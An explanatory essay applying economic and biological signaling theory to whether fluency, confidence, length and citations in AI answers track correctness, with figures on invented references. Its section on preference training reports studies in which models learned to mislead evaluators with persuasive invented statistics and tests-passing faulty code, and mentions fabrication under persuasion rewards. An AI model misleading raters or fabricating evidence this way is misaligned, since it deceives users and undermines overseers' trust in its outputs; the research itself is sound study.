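# Which signs of reliability in AI output still track correctness

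## What makes a signal honest, and what an AI system pays to send one

Someone who asks an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude whether two medicines interact will usually get a clear, well-written answer, but often has no direct way to judge whether it is right. They can still judge how the answer reads, whether it cites anything and how sure it sounds. These features are signals, meaning features of an output that a reader uses to judge whether the output is correct. A signal is honest if it appears more often, or more strongly, with correct outputs than with wrong ones, regardless of anyone's intentions.

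Economists and biologists have studied the same problem since the 1970s, calling it signaling theory. They looked at how job applicants signal to employers and how peacocks signal to peahens, and asked what stops a low-quality sender from copying a high-quality one.

### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered an employer who can observe an applicant's education but not their ability before hiring. In his basic example, schooling adds nothing to what a worker produces, but it can still sort applicants by ability as long as it is a greater burden for the less able. Spence counted money, time and psychic strain as parts of that burden.

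Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any sender, and the signal costs an able sender 4 and an unable one 12. The able sender gains 6 by sending it, while the unable one would lose 2 and so doesn't send it. A receiver who sees the signal can then infer that the sender is able. Economists call this a separating outcome because the two types of sender behave differently. For AI answers, the gap between 4 and 12 corresponds to a signal's differential cost, which is how much more costly or difficult the signal is to produce when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

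If a new tool cuts both costs to 1, each type gains 9 by sending the signal, so everyone sends it. In this pooling outcome, the signal no longer distinguishes able senders from unable ones. Receivers who notice will fall back on what they knew beforehand. If half of all senders are able, the signal is now worth about 5 to its sender instead of 10. That is still well above the cost of 1, and anyone who omits the signal looks unable, so everyone keeps sending it. Spence found in his own model that a job requirement can persist, and applicants can rationally meet it, even when it conveys no information.

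A cost difference alone does not prevent this. If the tool had only halved the costs, to 2 and 6, the unable sender would still pay three times as much as the able one and would still send. The signal separates them only if it costs the able sender less than being believed is worth, and the unable sender more. In Spence's example, workers produce either 1 or 2 and earn what the employer thinks they produce. A quantity *y* of schooling costs the less productive *y* and the more productive *y*/2. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling, the less productive stay away when 2 − *y\** is below 1, and the more productive comply when 2 − *y\**/2 is above 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore works. But if schooling comes only in lumps of one or three units, no threshold works, even though the cost difference is unchanged. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 makes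 the more productive spend more without improving the sorting. Similarly, an answer that displays more labour is not necessarily more likely to be correct.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies this model to AI text, arguing that polish no longer separates competent writers from the rest. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, describes the same change on a freelance job platform, where well-tailored proposals stopped helping workers get hired once everyone could generate them. Both cases fit the arithmetic above. But *Beyond "Made with AI"* also treats the split between fluency and truth as structurally inevitable. Spence's model supports that conclusion only for features of an answer that have become so easy to produce that they are worth including whether the answer is right or wrong.

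### When cheap talk informs

Cheap talk is a message that costs its sender the same whether it is true or false, and theorists usually set that cost at zero. Wolitzky (2024), in a set of MIT notes titled *Lecture 4*, points out that every cheap talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are uninformative and the receiver ignores them. But if sender and receiver want the same thing, full truthfulness is also an equilibrium. For example, you can believe a friend who tells you which platform your train leaves from, because they want you to catch it too.

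*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication when the sender's and receiver's interests partly align. In the textbook version of the model, the sender sees a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to act on the true number, while the sender wants the receiver to act on a number that is higher by a fixed amount, the bias. Exact reports cannot last, because the sender would exaggerate and the receiver would learn to discount them. The sender can still credibly convey which interval the number lies in. With a bias of 0.01 there can be up to seven intervals. With a bias of 0.12 there are at most two, one below 0.26 and one above. The boundary holds because a sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants the receiver to choose 0.38, which is equally far from the receiver's two possible responses, 0.13 and 0.63. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the only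 equilibrium is "babbling", in which messages convey no information about the number.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, as senders. The models revealed far more than the theory allows. At the largest bias, 0.12, their messages carried about 82% of the available information about the number, against 18% in the best equilibrium. They mostly stated the true number plus their bias, so regularly that a receiver could subtract the bias. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Some of the models could produce the vaguer equilibrium messages when given a hint about the number of intervals, so lack of skill does not explain why they revealed so much.

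This is encouraging, but it covers less than a reader needs. The prompt supplied the right number, so the experiment measured whether a model passes on information it has been given. A sincere sender writes the same message whether its view is right or wrong, and shared interests don't help a reader tell which it is. The candour also may not last. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite earlier work in which senders trained on their own payoffs became less informative as their bias grew.

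### What biologists got wrong about cost

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is believable because it is a burden. His idea became the handicap principle, which holds that a signal must burden its sender to be reliable. If the principle were true, a reader of AI output should look for signs that the output was hard to produce. Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that he took to confirm it, and textbook writers accepted his conclusion.

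Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, re-examined Grafen's model and found that it supports a different explanation of honesty. In the model, each further increase in display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. The low-quality male stays honest because exaggerating would harm him more than it would help, whatever effect honest display has on him. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, then showed mathematically that an honest signal can harm or benefit its sender by any amount. A child who reports a good school grade to their parents loses nothing and probably enjoys it. The parents can still believe the report if inventing a grade would end badly for the child.

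*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports experimental support from a game played by 196 students in Budapest. Signallers of high or low quality competed for a prize of 1,200 forints, and receivers succeeded only by giving it to high-quality signallers and withholding it from the others. In the conditions where theory predicts honesty, switching from the weak signal to the strong one cost low-quality players an extra 1,500 forints, more than the prize, and high-quality players an extra 200, less than the prize. The experimenters separately varied whether high-quality players paid 100 forints for the strong signal, paid nothing or received 100. The difference in switching costs affected reliability much more than this price did, and honesty remained very high even when high-quality players received money for sending the strong signal.

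The blue jay experiment in *Why not lie* fits both this result and the one on cheap talk. Birds with a common interest signalled honestly whatever the cost of signalling. When their interests conflicted, they signalled deceptively if the cost was low, but much less so if it was high.

The bitter dispute over handicaps is narrower in substance than its tone suggests. Grafen himself co-wrote *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018), which accepts that honest signals can place almost no burden on the sender if faking them would be burdensome enough, and keeps the word "handicap" for the burdensome end of a continuum. Both accounts have the same practical consequence for someone reading an AI answer. A great deal of text or computation is no evidence of correctness if a wrong answer could have used just as much, and a short feature that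 takes little computation can be excellent evidence if wrong answers seldom have it.

A signal isn't necessarily honest just because people still respond to it. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* argues that stable signals need only be honest on average. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) doubt that they need to be honest even on average. They point to mimicry, where an edible butterfly can grow the same warning pattern as a toxic one if both face the same trade-off in growing it.

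### Indices and checkable evidence

Some signals seem to need no incentive to keep them honest. Biologists call a signal an index when a physical cause ties it to what it shows. The standard example is the roar of a red deer stag, whose resonances depend on the length of the vocal tract and therefore on body size. (Spence used "index" more loosely, for traits an applicant cannot change, such as age, whether or not they relate to ability.) Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry explain in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* that faking a signal is too costly under costly signaling but impossible under the index hypothesis.

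Számadó, Zachar and Penn complain that researchers have not tested the physical constraints that supposedly prevent faking, and that it is hard to tell whether an animal cannot fake a signal or would gain nothing by faking it. In software, likewise, a test result may look impossible to fake only because no one has yet rewarded a model for getting round the test.

A sender whose evidence can be checked may withhold it but cannot lie about it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers in this position. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such "verifiable disclosure" at one end of a continuum, with cheap talk at the other. When disclosure is verifiable, silence becomes informative. Suppose ten sellers have goods ranging in quality from 1 to 10, and each can show a certificate for free. The seller of the 10 shows it. Buyers now know that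 silence means 9 or less, so the seller of the 9 shows theirs too, and this continues until only the seller of the 1 has a reason to stay silent.

In AI output, the counterpart to verifiable evidence is a source that the reader can open or a calculation that they can rerun. Missing evidence is a weaker sign of a bad answer here than in the theory, since a model may leave it out because the user asked for a short answer. The theory also depends on senders being unable to lie, but a language model can generate a reference to an article that does not exist. Until somebody looks it up, that reference is cheap talk, like any other sentence.

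### Signals without a sender's interests

An obvious objection to applying this to AI is that a job applicant wants the job, whereas a language model is usually thought to want nothing and to suffer nothing when it produces a falsehood. Talking about what the model "pays" therefore looks like a category mistake.

Signaling theory does not require the sender to want anything. Spence remarked that a student need not think of himself as signaling, and nobody supposes that a butterfly intends its wings as a signal. Rosenstock (2023) makes the point generally in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, which applies signaling theory to the conduct of AI developers. If we treat reward as fitness, so that better-rewarded strategies become more common in the next round, a stable signaling system can emerge without anyone reasoning, and a sender may have no intention behind a signal.

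Training selects among outputs in much the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a problem, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the training reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers resembling the high-scoring ones become more probable. Training pressure is this push towards higher-scoring answers. Over many rounds, the model's outputs gain features that raise the score and lose features that lower it.

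For an AI system, the cost of a signal is either lost reward or difficulty, meaning that the model rarely manages to produce the signal with a wrong answer. Spence's able and unable applicants are different people, but a single AI model produces both correct and wrong answers, so the cost must differ between answers.

The analogy is loose in at least one important respect, because a peahen chooses her own mate, while a developer chooses how a model's answers are scored in training. The person who later reads an answer may care about something the scoring never measured, and their disappointment doesn't change the model unless someone uses it in further training.

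### Where honesty can come from in AI output

On this account a feature of an AI answer can be an honest signal for three reasons.

- **It is harder to produce when the answer is wrong.** A real source that supports a true claim is usually easier to find than one that supports a false claim. This protection wears away as models get better at producing the feature regardless.
- **It brings a penalty when the answer is wrong.** The penalty may come during training, from a scoring rule that deducts points for misplaced confidence, or afterwards, from an audit that costs the supplier money. Either way, someone has to detect the error, and the expected loss has to exceed the gain.
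- **A mechanism ties it to correctness.** A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, accepts a derivation only if every step follows. The tie extends no further than what the mechanism checks, and a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass.

Training can make a signal more or less honest, depending on where the reward comes from. In preference training, a developer trains a model to produce answers that human or automated raters prefer. Typically, the raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. But raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct have to rely on signals, just as readers do. If they favour answers with references, a model can earn the same reward by finding real support or by generating something that resembles it, so training will tend to favour whichever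 is easier. Basing the reward on a check of the final answer, as with mathematics problems whose solutions the developer already knows, avoids this problem, but only for what the check covers.

Biologists call a trait a cue if it reveals something but did not evolve to inform anyone. In the model of Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, senders start to exaggerate a cue once receivers respond to it, and they exaggerate most when the cue was originally only weakly linked to quality. Exaggerated signals remain honest in that model because faking always harms a low-quality sender more than a high-quality one. Nothing guarantees that this condition holds for AI text, so one has to measure whether its signs of reliability track correctness.

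### Measuring how much a signal is worth

The likelihood ratio of a signal is the share of correct answers that have it divided by the share of wrong answers that have it. A ratio of 1 means the signal is useless. Multiplying the odds that an answer of this kind is correct by the ratio gives the odds for an answer that has the signal.

If a model answers 1,000 questions of some type and gets 80% right, a feature found in 90% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones will appear in 720 correct answers and 170 wrong ones. An answer with that feature is correct about 81% of the time, so the reader learns almost nothing from it. A second feature, found in 90% of the correct answers but only 10% of the wrong ones, will appear in 720 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so an answer with it is correct about 97% of the time. Someone who looked only at correct answers could not tell which feature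 was more useful, because both are equally common there.

| | Weak feature | Strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in correct answers | 90% | 90% |
| Appears in wrong answers | 85% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 9 |
| Chance correct if present | 81% | 97% |
| Chance correct if absent | 73% | 31% |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The share of answers that are correct to begin with matters as much as the ratio. On harder questions, where only 30% of answers are correct, the strong feature raises the probability that an answer is correct to about 79%, and the weak one raises it to 31%. Multiplying the ratios of several features is valid only if the features are independent among correct answers and also among incorrect ones. Two features that come from the same habit of style don't meet this condition.

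Many signals come in degrees, such as a stated confidence of 60% or 95%. For these, researchers usually report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. The AUROC measures only ranking, so a high value does not mean that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

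All of these figures can change. Suppose that raters come to like the strong feature and training rewards it, until it appears in 99% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. The feature is now more common among correct answers than before, but its likelihood ratio has dropped from 9 to 1.1. On the original questions, an answer with the feature is now correct about 81% of the time, but a reader who relies on the old measurement will still believe the figure is 97%.

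## Discounting fluency, length and assured tone

Readers first notice how well an AI answer reads, how long it is and how sure it sounds. These features deserve very little weight as evidence that the answer is correct. Current models write fluently whether or not they have the right answer, so the likelihood ratio of fluency should be close to 1. Polish should therefore neither raise nor lower a reader's confidence in the answer.

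Readers give these surface features too much weight because people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to process. *Beyond "Made with AI"* argues that this habit was somewhat useful when articulate prose still took education and editing to produce. Hiring provides the best measurements of what happens when it no longer takes that effort.

### What happened to tailored job proposals

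On Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace, employers post short jobs, and workers bid a price and submit a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT partway through that period, in November 2022, and the platform added its own proposal-writing tool the following April. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, giving signs that the worker had read and understood the particular job twice the weight of clear English, a professional tone, and mentions of relevant skills and experience.

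Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote more tailored ones and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The effort behind this signal was small, since the average worker took about a minute and a half to read the post and apply.

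| Observed on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Bid reduction that helps as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | 0.0 |
| Change in that chance when time spent doubles | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

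Afterwards, workers who took care over their proposals were still more likely to do good work, but employers could no longer identify them from the proposals. Proposals written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9 points, and among them higher scores went with *less* time spent. Scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer predicted how the job would go. The completion figures cover only workers who were hired, which probably weakens the measured link between score and completion in both periods. Even so, the later estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

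Galdin and Silbert scored tailoring separately from general qualities such as good English and professional tone. Before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring, but the value they put on the general qualities was already indistinguishable from zero. In 2024, employers still gave tailoring more than half of its old dollar value, although it no longer predicted a five-star result. They may have been slow to adjust, or they may have learned something from tailoring that ratings don't capture.

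These findings are observed, but the study's most striking figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to estimate workers' abilities and costs, then calculated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler workers lose out because they tend to have higher costs, and price matters more when proposals are uninformative. Workers' visible records, including their reputation on the platform, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers can learn little about ability from them. Nobody has observed these hiring shifts in the real market, where proposals kept some of their signal and AI also changed the work itself. The simulation deliberately leaves out that change in the work.

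Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform using a cruder measure of tailoring, the keyword overlap between cover letter and job post, across five million letters for web programming and internet marketing jobs. After the platform launched its writing tool, the correlation between tailoring and employer replies fell by 51%, and the correlation with offers fell by 79%, while past reviews became slightly more predictive. Workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, but employers couldn't see which ones, so letters that people had written themselves presumably lost credibility too. The weakest writers gained most from the tool, as one would expect if it was reducing the differences between letters that had made them informative.

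### AI help can also sharpen a signal

Even when AI makes writing easy, a pitch can still carry information about its writer's expertise. In the model Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright present in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, experts and non-experts become harder to tell apart if AI improves non-experts' pitches more, but easier to tell apart if it improves experts' pitches much more.

In a 2023 test, 343 people wrote job or start-up pitches. Each wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first alone and then with ChatGPT available. Another 801 people with relevant experience, who knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT's help, estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

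When pitch writers had access to ChatGPT, evaluators' screening errors rose by 4% to 9%. The effect is small and depends on the measure. The average squared error went from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. Evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher for quality, but on average they put the chance of expertise at 45% with or without ChatGPT, so they had discounted the polish about correctly. They were still worse at telling *which* writers were experts, because discounting a less informative signal prevents misplaced trust but does not recover the lost information.

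Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT instead helped the experts more, perhaps because they knew the vocabulary of their field and could guide its output. There is some evidence that evaluators judged this group more accurately as a result.

All three studies concern people's ability, so they offer only limited evidence about whether AI answers are true. A proposal is evidence about the person who will later do the job, whereas a chatbot's reader has to tell right answers from wrong ones that come from the same source. The decline of the cover letter shows that people can go on rewarding a feature after it has stopped predicting what they want, but it doesn't show how reliable a fluent AI answer is.

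### What readers get from an AI answer

*Beyond "Made with AI"* reports a more direct test. Each of 81 people read three short academic summaries and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The experimenters wrote the fabricated summaries to match the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. One placed the origin of silk in a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Without any label or other aid, readers rated the fabrications higher on average (6.28) than the true texts (5.78), but the difference was well within chance (p = .43), so readers showed no detectable ability to distinguish true texts from fabricated ones. One participant explained that the texts "sound believable and well written".

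The experimenters had deliberately excluded experts and matched the texts' surface features, so readers had little else to judge by. The comparison is also rougher than it looks, because both fabrications in this condition were about silk or matcha, while the true text was always about quantum computing, a topic people may find less believable.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people genuine answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all older models by now, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their answers, which users normally don't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Most of the information about correctness in those probabilities therefore didn't reach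 readers through the prose.

A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the barest version was a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Readers trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence, and the data favour no real difference between the two. Readers also believed answers worded "I am sure" more than those worded "I am somewhat sure", and believed "I am not sure" least, even though the experimenters had assigned these phrases without regard to how confident the model was.

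Most participants knew little about the subjects, and their impressions did not help them correct the model. When they overruled it on multiple-choice questions, their answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's were right 39% of the time.

An AUROC of 0.59 gives a reader little help in judging an answer. A reader who marks each answer as convincing or unconvincing would reach that figure if they found 59% of right answers convincing and 41% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. For a model that is right 80% of the time, finding an answer convincing would raise the probability that it is right from 80% to about 85%. At 0.54, the figure for long explanations, the probability would rise to about 82%. Both AUROCs reflect the reader's whole impression, including whatever they knew about the subject, so surface features alone are probably less informative.

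Other studies also found a gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with AI help reported an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in their wrong judgments. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how a model would answer a follow-up question. Seeing the model's explanation raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61% to 63%.

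### How training can reward sounding right

Models could in principle write worse when they are wrong, and readers could learn to notice. Preference training works against this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trace the problem to a gap between the correctness that developers want and the predicted approval that training rewards. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference training.)

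Raters in a hurry approve some wrong answers because the answers are assertive, long or flattering, and training on those ratings teaches the model to favor the same qualities. Being right is one way to score well, but when the model can't work out the right answer, it can only improve the presentation. Wrong answers tend to lose the signs that raters used to catch mistakes, because answers that show those signs score badly.

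Wen and colleagues tested this on two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes for each. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose in all three set-ups:

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
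| Story questions, predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, but it made their mistakes harder to detect. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, and its invented evidence was sometimes nonsense. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics were persuasive. Faulty programs passed all the tests that evaluators thought to write, and they were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

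Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious problems with this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in its code that training had cut each story to about a tenth of the average story's length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The program that assigned rewards had not seen the story at all. A model cannot learn to be right under these conditions, so it is no surprise that it learned to be persuasive. When they reran one of the three set-ups with the full story, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

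Wen and colleagues replied, in a forum version of the critique, that the flawed supervision was part of the design, because real raters can't check a long document in a few minutes either. That is true of many rating jobs, but the paper did not mention the shortened stories, which probably inflated the effect. Chandna and colleagues, however, did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they measured how often the retrained model was right but not how convincing its remaining errors were. Training could make a model right more often but also make its mistakes harder to spot, and a reader faced with a single answer needs to know about both.

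Newer work supports the mechanism, and even Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists, but how strongly it affects today's assistants is still an open question. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) finds that rewarding a model only for how far it shifts people's beliefs makes it misbehave much more, including by fabricating information. Better-designed rewards improved both its conduct and its persuasiveness. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a model to imitate persuasive text made it better at changing people's attitudes. A further round of preference training, however, added nothing measurable. Both studies deal with models trained to persuade, and neither measures whether ordinary preference training makes a current assistant's wrong answers more convincing.

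### What the surface still reveals

Visible flaws in an answer can be much more informative than their absence. If an answer gives two different dates for the same event, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones contain a contradiction. For a model that is right 80% of the time, finding a contradiction lowers the probability that the answer is correct to about 29%, while finding none raises it only to about 81%. So it is worth checking an answer for contradictions, but finding none is little reason to trust it more. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training can also make contradictions rarer in wrong answers, which would make their absence even less informative.

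A vague answer, such as that a medicine "may interact with some other drugs", is hard to fault because it claims very little. It may well be true and still be useless to someone who wants to know about two particular drugs. A precise answer is more useful, partly because somebody can check it, but its precision is not evidence that it is correct. In Wen and colleagues' study, made-up statistics in a wrong argument persuaded an evaluator, and on Freelancer.com, AI made specific detail easy to produce. A reader who gets a vague answer can ask for the exact claim and then check it.

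Readers can also tell from the surface of an answer whether it addresses the question. Someone who asks about tenancy law in Scotland and gets an answer that cites English statutes throughout can see the problem without being a lawyer. This kind of mismatch is harder to notice in a long answer, which is another reason not to treat length as a sign of reliability.

### Knowing that an AI wrote it

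Some readers look for signs of AI authorship instead, and some platforms label AI text. Neither helps a chatbot user judge an answer, because the chatbot's right and wrong answers are all AI-written, which makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1. In a mixed collection of human and AI texts, a label is informative only to the extent that the two groups differ in accuracy. That difference varies by subject and changes with each generation of models, and it can't show which of the labelled texts are wrong.

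People react to AI labels, but not consistently. Among the experiments that *Beyond "Made with AI"* reviews, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people think the headlines were less accurate, even when they were true or written by a human. Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) found that labels reduced belief in misleading AI-generated image posts, as intended. Li and Yang (2024) found no significant overall effect on health content. In a study by Spearing and colleagues (2025), a general warning that AI makes mistakes lowered people's trust in the system but did not stop them from relying on a particular misleading article.

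The 81-person study also tested a "Made with AI" banner. Without it, readers gave fabrications 6.28 and true texts 5.78. With it, they gave fabrications 5.04 and true texts 6.70. The choice of topics could explain this change better than the banner, which was identical on both kinds of text. With the banner, the fabricated text was always about quantum computing and the true ones were about silk or matcha, and without it the topics were reversed. All four averages come out as reported if readers mark any text on quantum computing down by about 1.1 points, mark true texts up by about 0.6 and take off 0.2 for the banner. Four averages can't confirm or rule out an explanation with this many adjustable parts. The study is therefore weak evidence both that labels help readers tell true texts from fabrications and that unaided readers see no difference.

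In the same study's third condition, readers also saw a sidebar showing how many of a text's claims had verified sources. They used this information as well as the prose, rating fabrications 3.93 and true texts 8.08, by far the widest gap of the three conditions. But the experimenters had set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right, and a working version did much worse when they audited it.

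## Checking citations: existence, relevance and support

Without such a sidebar, someone reading an AI answer sees only the citations and has to decide how far to follow them up.

Suppose an answer cites a clinical trial as evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 70. A reader can check the citation in four ways, each taking longer than the last.

1. Does the source exist? The reader opens the link or searches for the title, which takes seconds.
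2. Is it on the subject? The title and abstract usually settle this within a minute.
3. Does it support the sentence? The reader has to find the relevant passage. If the trial enrolled only people under 60, the sentence has no support, even though the paper is real and relevant.
4. Does the conclusion reflect all the cited evidence? Two other trials on the answer's own reference list may have found no effect, and the reader has to go through the whole list to find out.

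Checking that a cited page exists and is relevant takes less work than checking that it supports the sentence, but is also a weaker test of whether the sentence is correct. Real pages exist on almost every subject, so a model can attach one to a false sentence about as easily as to a true one. Finding a page that supports the sentence is usually harder when the sentence is false.

### Whether the source exists

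In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to research questions. When an address failed to open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed and the link had gone stale.

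By this measure, the systems had invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses. The highest figure came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, in which the model runs many searches and writes a long report. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of addresses failed to open, either because they were invented or because the links were stale. Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented addresses lower bounds, but the method can also overcount, since a real page that vanished before the archive visited it looks invented.

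The split between stale and invented links can also suggest how a system produces its citations. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, which is consistent with the agent finding them through a slightly outdated search index. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had no stale links, so all their dead links appeared to be invented. Those models may have been composing addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, although each cited only 300 to 400 addresses in the test.

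Most of these systems are now well out of date. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that 613 people donated from their everyday use of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Using the same categories, they found that only 1% to 2% of cited web addresses were invented. Newer models may explain part of the difference, and everyday questions probably need fewer obscure sources than research questions do.

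Models can fix most of the remaining broken links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests whether a link works, and let them replace any that failed. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their detailed breakdown still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented, perhaps because it includes addresses the model proposed and then dropped. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocks automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the totals. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were broken.

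A dead link is still a reason to distrust the sentence that cites it. But as more systems test their links before answering, working links will become almost as common in wrong answers as in right ones, so a working link will be only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

### Invented references in published papers

Invented references have also reached the scholarly literature. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare two audits that each covered about 2.5 million papers. Topaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers. The share of papers containing at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 across four collections of papers. The rate ranged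 from 0.21% of references on the biology preprint site bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, used mainly by social scientists.

Both audits found that the problem is growing, but their estimates of its size differ widely. For PubMed Central, a large biomedical archive that both covered, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for 2025 works out to 27 invented references per 10,000, and Topaz and colleagues' figures work out to fewer than one. The different methods probably explain much of this gap. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with an identifying number, so they would have missed an invented reference without one. Zhao and colleagues counted titles they could not find in databases and subtracted the share that was already unfindable before language models came into use. Anything else that has since made titles harder to match would inflate their figure. Neither audit establishes that a language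 model produced any particular reference.

A faulty detector can distort such estimates far more. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to any source. The second version, published in November, replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 invented references out of 9,012.

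The original program had read the references from PDF files. Converting a PDF to text often deletes spaces, so the program joined a reference's identifying number to the words after it, looked up the resulting string and found nothing. Of the 939 references it flagged, an automatic check confirmed 652 as real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably scraps of tables and captions. None was an invented reference. The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 invented references that İlter later found by reading the papers' source files. İlter made the final judgments with help from an AI assistant and no second human coder, but even if the four unresolved references were all invented, the rate would be only 0.19%.

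Even a good detector of invented references can raise mostly false alarms when such references are rare. At a rate of 0.14%, 10,000 references include 14 invented ones. A detector that catches all 14 and wrongly flags only 1% of the genuine references will also raise about 100 false alarms. Counting its flags would give a rate of 1.1%, eight times the true one, and nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. If a third of the references were invented, the same detector would raise 3,333 correct flags and about 67 false ones, so about 98% of its flags would be correct.

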